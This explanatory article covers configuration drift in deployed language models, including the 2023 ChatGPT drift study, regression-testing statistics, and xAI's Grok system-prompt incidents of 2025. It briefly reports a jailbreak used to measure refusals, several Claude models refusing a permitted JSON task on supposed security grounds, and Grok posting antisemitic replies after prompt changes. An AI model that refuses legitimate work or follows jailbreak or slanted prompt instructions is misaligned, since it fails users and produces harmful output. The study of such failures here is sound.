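# Configuration drift in machine-learning systems: how updates to prompts, checkpoints and fine-tuning data change behaviour, and what that does to audits

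## What makes up an AI system's configuration, and why it drifts

Configuration drift happens when a running computer system diverges from the set-up that someone tested, approved or documented. In a machine-learning system, such as a chatbot or a loan-screening tool, the configuration includes the model, which has learned patterns from data, as well as written instructions, default settings, safety filters, search and other tools, and the software that runs all of these. A change to any part can alter what the system does while its name stays the same, so earlier test results may no longer describe the system in use.

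### From servers to machine learning

The term "configuration drift" comes from server administration. Morris (2012), in *Configuration Drift*, applied it to servers that start out alike and grow apart through manual fixes, updates and entropy. Morris was unsure whether the term was original or came from Puppet Labs, a maker of configuration tools. Engineers could counter drift by rebuilding servers often or by running a tool that keeps reapplying the recorded set-up. *Configuration Synchronization* explains that such a tool reverts any change somebody makes outside it. Morris warned that these tools cover only part of a machine's state, because teams write specifications for the parts they care about most.

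According to *Snowflakes as Code*, a 2021 post from Infrastructure as Code, "configuration drift" used to mean inconsistency between servers and now means inconsistency between the running infrastructure and the code that describes it. The newer meaning, a mismatch between a running system and the record of it, is the one that carries over to AI. A server's owner has both the record and the machine and can compare them. A company that rents a language model over the internet can't make that comparison, because it has only part of the record and doesn't hold the machine.

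In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described "configuration debt" as one variety of technical debt, a metaphor for the extra work that moving quickly now creates later. They reported that lines of configuration in a mature system can far outnumber lines of ordinary code. Any of these lines can contain a mistake, yet researchers and engineers may treat configuration as an afterthought. Their examples include a logging error that corrupts one input for a few days in September, and an input that exists in the training data but not in the live service, so that engineers have to find a substitute.

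The paper also contains the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts clicks on advertisements from several inputs. If the typical values of one input shift, the importance of all the others may shift too, and adding or deleting an input can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues extend the principle to learning settings, the selection of data and "essentially every other possible tweak". Even correcting an input can make predictions less accurate, for example when its values have always been too high and the model has adapted to that.

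They based the slogan on experience and offered no measurements. Taken literally, it is an overstatement, since many changes have no noticeable effect. In practice, it means that the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect, so someone has to test the whole system again to find out what changed.

### The layers of a deployed language model

The systems that Sculley and colleagues described mostly sat inside one company, but a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, often involves more than one. One organisation, the provider, trains the model and usually serves it through an API, an interface through which other programs send requests and receive replies. Another, the deployer, builds it into a product. Sometimes a third company hosts it. Each can change different layers, and how quickly it does so depends on how much review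 it imposes on itself, so the speeds given below are rough.

| Layer | What it is | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training sets | The provider; for openly published weights, anyone who runs them | Weeks or months to train; much less to switch to an existing set |
| System prompt | Instructions that come before every user's message | The provider in its own app, the deployer in its product | Minutes |
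| Default settings | Values that apply when nobody chooses others, such as randomness or length of reasoning | The provider; deployers can override many of them | Minutes |
| Filters | Separate programs that screen requests and answers | Provider, host or deployer | Minutes to move a threshold, longer to train a new filter |
| Retrieval and tools | A search step that adds documents to the prompt; programs that the model can call | Mostly the deployer | From one model call to the next |
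| Routing | Software that picks the model or machine for each request | Provider or host | From one request to the next |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each weight | Whoever hosts the model | Hours or days |
| Serving software | Remaining code between the request and the reply | Provider or host | As fast as any software release |

Weights take the longest to make. A checkpoint is a set of weights that the provider saves at one point in training. A checkpoint ready for release has usually been through three stages. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of example conversations with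 good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests. To make an update, a provider can take an existing checkpoint and repeat the later stages with new examples or new rewards. Every stage adjusts the same weights, so training meant to improve the model's code can also change its tone or how readily it refuses requests.

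Changes to the other layers can arrive within days of a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The model names did not change. A customer who tested Sol's handling of images on 23 September had tested a configuration that was replaced two days later.

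On 30 October OpenAI began letting customers of its Agents API, a service for running models on multi-step tasks, replace the list of tools during a session. Some replacements take effect at the next call to the model. The same day, the company made its software condense long conversations in the background by default. Deployers who had never changed that setting got the new behaviour without editing anything.

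Filters can have several parts. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scans every conversation for information related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Two of the three models have a second classifier, which monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer halfway while a separate model checks it. If OpenAI changed either classifier's threshold, users would see more or fewer refusals even though the model's weights stayed the same.

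Precision and routing are harder to observe. Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory and slightly alters the arithmetic. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what AI companies disclose, found that the hosting company Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format and publishes that fact, while another host, Groq, serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision. No provider in the survey's sample includes a request's route in its replies.

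Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that the provider has not publicly linked to a named version and a date. By that definition, OpenAI's image fix was not silent, because the changelog entry lists the models and the date. An undisclosed change to a filter would be silent even if the weights stayed the same.

### Why answers vary when nothing has changed

Before anyone blames an update for a new answer, they have to allow for chance. At each step a language model computes a score z for every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual formula is

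pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much the draw favours the top scores. Suppose only two continuations are possible, "approve" with a score of 2 and "decline" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the system produces "approve" 73 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5 the figure is 88 per cent, at T = 2 it is 62 per cent, and as T approaches zero the top score always wins. Two identical loan applications can therefore get different answers from an unchanged system. A new default temperature, on the other hand, would move the approval rate by many points with no change to the weights.

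The variation compounds in long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer had a 95 per cent chance of coming up again, the exact wording would recur about once in 28,500 attempts.

A temperature of zero removes most of this variation, though rounding in the hardware can leave some. Customers cannot always set the temperature. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for custom temperatures. Abraham and Bucknall add that a zero temperature or a fixed random seed steadies the output of one version but does not guarantee that the same version will still be available next month.

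For *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven versions of Anthropic's Claude through its public website. They ran each prompt three to five times, and some responses passed every check in one run and failed in another. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they interpreted as an unannounced infrastructure change. This is weak evidence, because a function that fails one time in ten by chance will pass three runs in a row 73 per cent of the time, and will fail at least once in the next three runs 27 per cent of the time. Chishti and colleagues themselves list new weights, modified safety policies, changes in the serving system and normal randomness as causes that a deployer struggles to tell apart.

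### Alias and snapshot

A snapshot is a model name that refers to one fixed version. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at newer versions. Google Cloud says its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. OpenAI's model reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as saying that the company never silently changes models in its API, with `chatgpt-4o-latest` as an explicit exception. The model behind a name that looks like a fixed version can also change. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and kept the name.

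You can't tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Snapshot names often include a date, but Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* therefore lists `claude-sonnet-4-6` as a snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version. GPT-6 Astra's only listed snapshot is the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

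A snapshot does not fix the whole configuration either. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind a model ID constant, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It tells customers who notice unexpected differences on a previously stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Anthropic describes these differences as minor and occasional. They may be, but a customer with a narrow use may find them larger or more frequent.

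Snapshots also expire. Google released `gemini-1.5-pro-001` on 24 May 2024 and retired it exactly a year later. Requests for a retired model typically return an error.

### When the world changes instead

Data drift occurs when the world changes but the system does not. A spam filter trained on last year's mail gets worse as senders find new tricks. Sculley and colleagues suggest a simple check for this, comparing the distribution of predictions with that of actual outcomes. If a model predicts that 5 per cent of borrowers will default and 9 per cent do, something has changed.

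The alarm does not identify the cause, but rerunning old inputs can help find it. Suppose a model is less accurate on March's loan applications than it was on January's. If rerunning January's applications in March gives the same answers as before, allowing for random variation from sampling, data drift is the more likely cause. If the answers differ by more than that, the configuration has changed.

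One kind of drift can lead to the other. Engineers often set by hand the score above which a system acts. Retraining on fresh data is a sensible response to data drift, but it can make the old threshold wrong. Retrieval makes the two kinds of drift even harder to separate. When a company adds a new price list to the documents behind its chatbot, both the world and the text the model receives have changed. For audits, it is safer to count the document collection as configuration and keep dated copies. Sculley and colleagues recommend frozen copies for unstable inputs in general, though these become somewhat stale and need upkeep.

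### What an auditor has to establish

An output is auditable if someone else can establish which configuration produced it, what had changed, who approved the change, and whether anyone can rerun the case and get the same result. The 2015 paper already covers much of what this requires. It recommends that engineers should be able to see the difference between two configurations at a glance, and that every configuration should be reviewed and stored in a repository. Sculley and colleagues were less hopeful about exact reruns, because some algorithms are randomised and the world changes.

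In an invented example, a lender uses a hosted language model, called by an alias, to sort loan applications into "approve" and "decline". Its log stores the application, the model's answer, the time and the words "model: v1". On 10 February an engineer adds a line to the system prompt that treats gaps in employment as a risk. On 3 March the provider points the alias at a new checkpoint. The log on its own doesn't show which prompt or checkpoint produced each decision.

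| Period | What answered as "v1" | Applications | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 9 February | Old checkpoint, original prompt | 4,000 | 800 (20%) |
| 10 February to 2 March | Old checkpoint, prompt with the new line | 2,000 | 560 (28%) |
| 3 to 31 March | New checkpoint, prompt with the new line | 3,000 | 720 (24%) |

The lender's quarterly report gives v1 a decline rate of 23 per cent, but none of the three configurations had that rate. In June, an applicant turned down on 5 March complains that a career break counted against her. The log doesn't show that the prompt mentioned employment gaps that day, or that the system had changed twice since January. No one had approved the engineer's line, and the lender didn't know about the new checkpoint.

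The jump to 28 per cent in February might also reflect a different mix of applicants. The lender could check this by running January's applications through the February prompt, if the old checkpoint is still available under a snapshot name. To reproduce January's decisions, it would also need the original prompt, which the engineer may have overwritten.

A better log would record the snapshot name, the full prompt, the settings, the list of tools, the version of any document collection and who approved each change. Chishti and colleagues have deployers record a model identifier and a time with every test. The time is useful if the provider keeps a history of what it was serving and is willing to share it. Otherwise, the lender can fully document its own prompt and settings but not the provider's routing, filters, precision and serving software.

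## Comparing two versions on a fixed test: the 2023 ChatGPT study

A deployer who can't see the provider's side of the configuration can still put the same questions to two versions of a model and compare the answers. The best-known attempt is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which reported that GPT-4's accuracy on a test of prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent in three months. Some users already suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse and took this as proof. The models are now several generations old, but the dispute over those numbers is still a good guide to what such a comparison can and can't establish.

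### Two snapshots and three editions of the paper

OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through its API as dated snapshots, one of each from March 2023 and one from June. Chen and colleagues sent identical prompts to both snapshots of each model, using the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The July version of their paper covered four tasks. A revision on 1 August expanded these to eight, and another followed on 31 October. Some figures changed between versions, and people quote from all three.

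| Task (number of items) | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only (500) | 97.6% → 2.4% | 7.4% → 86.8% | July |
| Primes and composites (1,000) | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% | August, October |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% | August, October |
| Sensitive questions answered (100) | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% | All three |
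| Opinion questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% | October |
| Wikipedia search agent, exact answers (7,405) | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% | August, October |
| Code accepted as delivered (50) | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% | All three |
| Same code with extra text removed (50) | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% | October |
| US medical licensing exam (340) | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% | August, October |
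| Visual puzzles (467) | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% | August, October |

Small discrepancies remain between and within the editions. GPT-4 answered 23.4 per cent of the opinion questions in June according to the August edition, but 22.1 per cent according to the October edition. The June medical score is 82.4 per cent in the October text and 82.1 per cent in the chart beside it.

The results were mixed. GPT-3.5 improved at arithmetic while GPT-4 got worse. GPT-4 also became more resistant to a popular "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. When Chen and colleagues wrapped their sensitive questions in it, GPT-4 answered 78 per cent of them in March but 31 per cent in June. James Zou, one of the three authors, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better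 or worse in general.

### Behaviour and capability

The main objection came from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023). In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they distinguished capability, meaning what a model can do under some prompt, from behaviour, meaning what it does with the prompt it is given. They argued that capability comes from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while regular fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability. On this account, a model's behaviour should shift a good deal between updates while its capabilities stay roughly the same, and they found nothing in the study that contradicted this.

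That picture fits the models of 2023 better than newer ones, which get much of their skill at coding and mathematics from reinforcement learning after pre-training. The distinction still holds, because a wrong answer to one prompt doesn't show that every other prompt would fail too.

### A prime-number test without composites

Every one of the 500 numbers in the July test was prime, so a model's score was just the share of times it answered "yes". Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves) in the same range, from 1,000 to 20,000. They made these by multiplying pairs of primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of the composites prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction.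 In their view, all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and only the default guess had changed, perhaps because one round of fine-tuning included more primes and another more composites.

Chen and colleagues responded by adding 500 composites of their own to the test. In the August edition of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which cites the critique, GPT-4's accuracy falls by 33 percentage points instead of 95. The new breakdown supports the objection for June, when GPT-4 answered "composite" to almost 99 per cent of the numbers, which earns a score of about 50 per cent on a test that is half composites. In March, however, GPT-4 identified 70 per cent of the composites as well as 98 per cent of the primes, so it can't have been guessing "prime" every time.

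The two teams chose their composites differently, which may account for most of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67 per cent of which are even or end in 5. Someone who answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score about 84 per cent on their test, which is what GPT-4 scored in March, though the match doesn't prove that the model worked this way. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers, judged the logic mostly sound, and found the right conclusion in seven. But they also report that it wrote that 4,323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3, although 4,323 is 3 × 1,441. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed something similar in the July data, where the model would list all the divisors it needed to try and then assert that none worked.

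The August edition attributes the drop to a change in how GPT-4 responded to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt tells the model to think step by step before answering. In March GPT-4 wrote out the steps, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June the average was 3.9 characters, about the length of a bare "[No]". Asking for steps raised the March score from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent and made almost no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the steps were missing, but thought this irrelevant because the model hadn't carried out the divisions even when it wrote the steps down.

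The happy-number task is better evidence for Chen and colleagues. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits ends at 1; 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. About a third of the intervals contained exactly one, so always answering "one" would have scored close to GPT-4's June result of 35.2 per cent. No constant answer would have come near the March result of 83.6 per cent. The March version scored only 27.0 per cent without the request for steps, so writing out its working did help. The June version no longer wrote out its working, which is still a change in behaviour, but its answers to this prompt don't show whether it could have done the sums under another.

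### Code in the wrong wrapping

The 50 coding problems came from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and the prompt asked for only code. Chen and colleagues submitted each unedited answer to the site's automatic judge. In June, GPT-4 began putting its code between the punctuation marks that make a chat window display a code block. Those marks aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole answer.

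Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised the model for trying to be helpful and never checked whether the code was correct. The second objection is slightly wrong, because the judge accepted an answer only if it ran and passed the problem's tests. However, the test counted correct code with extra text around it as a failure, along with code that was wrong. The October edition of the paper separates the two. With the extra text removed, GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, against 26 in March. Fifty problems are too few to be confident that its programming had improved, but there is no sign that it had declined.

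The share of answers that someone could run without editing therefore did fall from 52 to 10 per cent. This share does not measure programming skill, although many people have quoted it as if it did.

In a still more extreme case from the October edition, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 200 scientific papers, asked whether each contained numbers, and told it to answer yes or no in square brackets. Compliance fell from 99.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent because the June version wrote "[Yes]" where the earlier one had written "[yes]". The instruction as printed doesn't mention capital letters, so it is debatable whether the June version disobeyed it. But a program that searched for the exact string "[yes]" would still have stopped working.

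Formatting could also contribute to an improvement in scores. The Wikipedia search agent used a pipeline built on LangChain, a software framework, which required the model's replies to follow a fixed format. In March GPT-4 often found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, so the pipeline returned an error message. This was at least part of the reason it scored 1.2 per cent in March, compared with 37.8 per cent in June.

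### What this meant for developers

The fall in executable code came with a version change that OpenAI had announced, although Chishti and colleagues cite it as an example of drift "without any version change". According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company published the June versions on 13 June and moved the general names `gpt-4` and `gpt-3.5-turbo` to them on 27 June. Developers who wanted the old behaviour could request `gpt-4-0314`. This was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition.

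Developers didn't get a description of how answers would differ. The announcement promised better steering through the system prompt and a new ability to call outside functions, but didn't warn about code formatting or shorter answers to "think step by step". Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but still asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia who had built data interfaces on GPT, told Scientific American that he had the same experience. When a behaviour that a developer has come to rely on changes, he said, the whole application starts to misbehave.

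On 20 July, OpenAI conceded that some tasks might get worse even when most of its metrics improved. It also delayed retiring the March snapshots from September 2023 until June 2024 at the earliest.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this part of the case. They wrote that it is little comfort to a frustrated user to hear that the capability still exists and merely needs a new prompt. In a talk that October, they said they had found changed behaviour on certain prompts but no evidence of lost capability. A developer whose program fed GPT-4's answers straight into Python had an outage on 27 June in either case, but the repair depends on which of the two changed. A few lines of code that strip the wrapping will fix a change in formatting, while a developer whose model can no longer solve the problem needs another model.

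Updating a model without changing its API name still causes large shifts in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

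### Averages and negative flips

Software engineers guard against such surprises with regression testing. They keep a fixed set of test cases, rerun it after every change, and compare the results with the earlier ones. A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable before the change but isn't afterwards. Which behaviours count as regressions depends on the user. One practitioner interviewed for *Zeno* (2023), a paper about a tool for evaluating models, had to move from Google's speech-to-text service to Amazon's because an update stopped Google's from transcribing filler words such as "um". Most customers would call that an improvement, but this team's product needed the filler words.

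An average score can hide changes in individual answers. A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. If an update fixes 100 answers out of 1,000 and breaks another 100, accuracy stays the same, but the product no longer works for a customer who relied on the answers that broke.

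The medical exam in the 2023 study comes close to this. GPT-3.5's average moved by less than one point between March and June, yet 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. Some of those changes will have been from one wrong answer to another, so at most about 14 per cent of the questions, or nearly 50 out of 340, went from right to wrong. GPT-4's score fell by 4.5 points while 12.2 per cent of its answers changed, so up to 8 per cent of its answers went from right to wrong, partly offset by corrections.

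Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, measured the effect across six real updates, three to image-tagging services and three to language models that answer questions. Between March and November 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 gained 3.8 points on a collection of 4,470 questions, with partial credit for overlapping words. Its score rose on 21.2 per cent of the questions and fell on 14 per cent, which is more than 600 questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, they summarise an update with two numbers. If b is the share of items that get better and w the share that get worse, then

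μ = b − w

σ² = (b + w) − (b − w)²

μ is the change in accuracy, and σ measures how much that change varies across items. If both are zero, the update changed no outcomes. In the example with 100 answers fixed and 100 broken, μ is zero but σ is about 0.45, which should prompt a customer to look more closely.

Flips can also cluster in "slices", groups of examples with something in common. To find them, Eyuboglu and colleagues used an algorithm to group examples on which the two versions performed differently, then had a person name each group and check a sample of it. They found 63 slices on which an update made performance significantly worse. Google's image tagger became 0.7 points more accurate overall between 2020 and 2022, but 17.7 points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white pictures. A newspaper that used it to search its photo archive would have had a worse product after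 the upgrade. This kind of search will find some differences by chance, though, and a few of the slices are small (one has 41 questions), so anyone who finds a worrying slice should test it again on fresh examples.

Release notes cannot replace such a list. For example, Microsoft described the February 2022 update to its image service as "general performance and AI quality improvements".

### How many test cases are enough

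A fall from 52 to 10 per cent is obvious on 50 problems. Smaller falls also matter but are harder to detect. In spring 2026, one line in a prompt lowered the performance of Anthropic's Claude Code on a coding evaluation by 3 per cent. Suppose a deployer wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent. By convention, the test uses a 5 per cent significance level, so it raises a false alarm one time in 20 when accuracy hasn't changed, and 80 per cent power, so it detects a real fall of this size four times in five. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.842.

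If each version answers a different random set of questions, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new accuracy. With 0.80 and 0.77, the square is 7.85, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1771 = 0.3371, and the denominator is 0.0009. That gives about 2,940 questions per version, or 5,880 in all.

Most of that number pays for luck in the draw, because one version may happen to get harder questions. Giving both versions the same questions removes this source of noise. Only the flips then carry information, and the formula becomes

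n = (1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

where d is the share of items that flip in either direction and δ is the fall in accuracy. The quantity d − δ² is the σ² of Eyuboglu and colleagues. Suppose 10 per cent of answers flip, 6.5 per cent for the worse and 3.5 per cent for the better, so that d = 0.10 and δ = 0.03. The first term is 0.620 and the second 0.265. Their sum squared is 0.783, and dividing by 0.0009 gives about 870 questions. In a typical run, roughly 57 of them would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

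The saving depends on how often answers flip. If 20 per cent flipped with the same net fall, the deployer would need about 1,740 questions. Some answers also flip without an update. When Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, 2.8 per cent of answers differed between runs of the March version and 7.0 per cent between runs of the June version, compared with 27 per cent between the two versions. A deployer should therefore run the old version twice to measure this noise. If 7 per cent of answers differ between those runs and 10 per cent differ between the old and new versions, most of the individual flips are probably noise, although a change in the average may still be real.

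By this standard, the medical exam was slightly too small to detect GPT-4's 4.5-point fall reliably. With 340 questions and 12 per cent of answers flipping between versions, a fall would have to be about 5 points for the test to detect it four times in five.

### A gate in front of the update

In *Test Before You Deploy*, from April 2026, Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers make passing regression tests a formal condition for adopting a new model. Their scheme has three parts. A "production contract" lists the behaviour an application requires, with measurable thresholds. A test suite groups prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause, so that a gain in one group can't hide a loss in another. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the update if any group misses its threshold.

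Their example is an assistant that writes code for servers. Code that queries a database must pass more than 95 per cent of its tests, including the mandatory ones. Output in JSON, a format for passing data between programs, must follow the formatting rules every time. Security checks must find no violations. If a new model scores 99 per cent on the database tests but produces one malformed JSON file, the model fails the gate and someone has to review it. The team can then adapt the prompt, change the workflow around the model or fall back on another model, and rerun the tests.

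Absolute thresholds like the last two are awkward for a system with random output. A model that formats its output correctly 99.5 per cent of the time has about a 39 per cent chance of making at least one formatting error in 100 prompts, so the gate would often block a model no worse than the one already in use. A model that completes 100 tests without a security violation could still have a true violation rate of nearly 3 per cent. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many repetitions are enough.

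The evidence from Chishti and colleagues is thin. Their Claude test used 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output, and they generated the responses by hand. Structured output varied most from model to model. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra metadata, and three of the models returned empty JSON, citing security concerns, on a task that Haiku 3.5 completed. A gate should catch failures like these, but the team lists examples without giving failure rates. They also compared models that Anthropic sells under different names, which tells us little about successive updates to one model. Each prompt makes up 4 per cent of the suite, more than the 3-point fall in the calculation above. The exercise shows that a team can write such tests, but not that a gate would have stopped a harmful update and let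 a harmless one through.

The scheme also assumes that the deployer decides when to switch versions. Deployers who request a snapshot by name can test its successor before switching, but they can keep the old version only until the provider retires it. In June 2023, OpenAI initially gave customers three months. If deployers use an alias, the provider decides when to switch. They can then test the new version only after users have received answers from it, and they can't go back unless the provider keeps the old version available. The same is true when the provider changes filters or serving software behind a fixed snapshot name.

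In those cases the gate can only warn of a change, not block it. It can still be worth having, especially if the deployer has a second model ready. Statistical tests on the spread of a model's outputs can make it more sensitive. How much damage it prevents depends on how often it runs. The invented lender from earlier handled about 100 applications a day in March. If it had run its tests once a week, as many as 700 applicants could have received decisions from the new checkpoint before anyone at the lender tested it.

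## A system prompt changed without review: Grok in May and July 2025

In May 2025, after someone edited its system prompt without approval, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and television. In July, during a fault that lasted 16 hours, it praised Hitler and posted a series of antisemitic remarks. xAI traced both incidents to the bot's instructions and reported no change to the model's weights. A weekly test run at a random time has about a one-in-ten chance of coinciding with a 16-hour fault.

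Both incidents involved the version of Grok that answers when somebody mentions @grok on X, Musk's social network. Its replies are public, so users found each problem within hours. A fault in a private business tool might have lasted much longer.

### The edit of 14 May

xAI dated the May edit to about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. In examples from Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and another asked about a baseball player's salary. Both got remarks about South Africa. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist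 responses* (2025), and CNBC reproduced it. The replies stopped within hours, and somebody deleted many of them.

xAI did not name the editor, and VentureBeat noted that it gave no technical detail about what had changed. The best-known wording comes from Grok itself, in a reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reprints it: an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". The wording may be accurate, because a model can copy out its own system prompt. But it can also invent one, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned. Independent researchers put a similar instruction in front of ordinary questions and got similar answers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*.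 So an instruction like this is enough to cause the behaviour, though the experiment can't reveal which words were on xAI's servers.

A few words in a system prompt can influence every answer because the prompt comes before every conversation, and the model computes each new token from all the text ahead of it. A change can take effect as soon as the servers load it, with no retraining. Companies also edit system prompts to make ordinary corrections. Platformer describes a 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude that includes an instruction to recognise Donald Trump as president, because the model's training data ended in October 2024.

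The same speed means that an edit can go live without the testing that a new model gets. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and said that whoever made the May edit had circumvented it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports a similar case from February, when an employee added an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users spotted the line because xAI let them see the prompt, but only after the edit had gone live, and the company then removed it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, but also that the system was working as it should.

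After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store files with a history of changes. It also promised extra checks to prevent employees from editing a prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team.

### Sixteen hours in July

By xAI's account, the July incident began with a code update rather than an edit to the prompt. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model and prepares its input. The update unexpectedly brought in a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A reviewer who checked only the current prompt file would have found nothing wrong.

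On 8 July Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to "deal with" Jewish people. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI noticed the replies that morning but did not switch the bot off until about 3 pm.

To find the cause, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". In a prompt ablation, engineers give the model the posts that set off the bad replies, delete one instruction, and see whether the replies improve. Anthropic used the same method on Claude Code in 2026. xAI listed 11 restored instructions, so deleting them one at a time takes 11 experiments. But if either of two instructions can cause the behaviour alone, deleting one changes nothing, and the engineers may wrongly rule out both. Testing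 combinations takes many more experiments, because 11 instructions make 55 pairs and 165 groups of three, and each test needs several runs because the output is partly random.

xAI blamed three lines. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The third asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI did not publish figures for how often the bot misbehaved with and without each of them.

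None of the three instructions is extreme by itself, but on X the model also receives the thread it is replying to. If the thread contained neo-Nazi posts, the instruction to match their tone made a neo-Nazi reply more likely, and that reply became part of the thread for the next answer. This is a plausible explanation for extreme replies in such threads, but it is less convincing for the cases, also reported by Engadget, in which the bot produced Nazi references without any such cue.

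### Doubts about xAI's explanations

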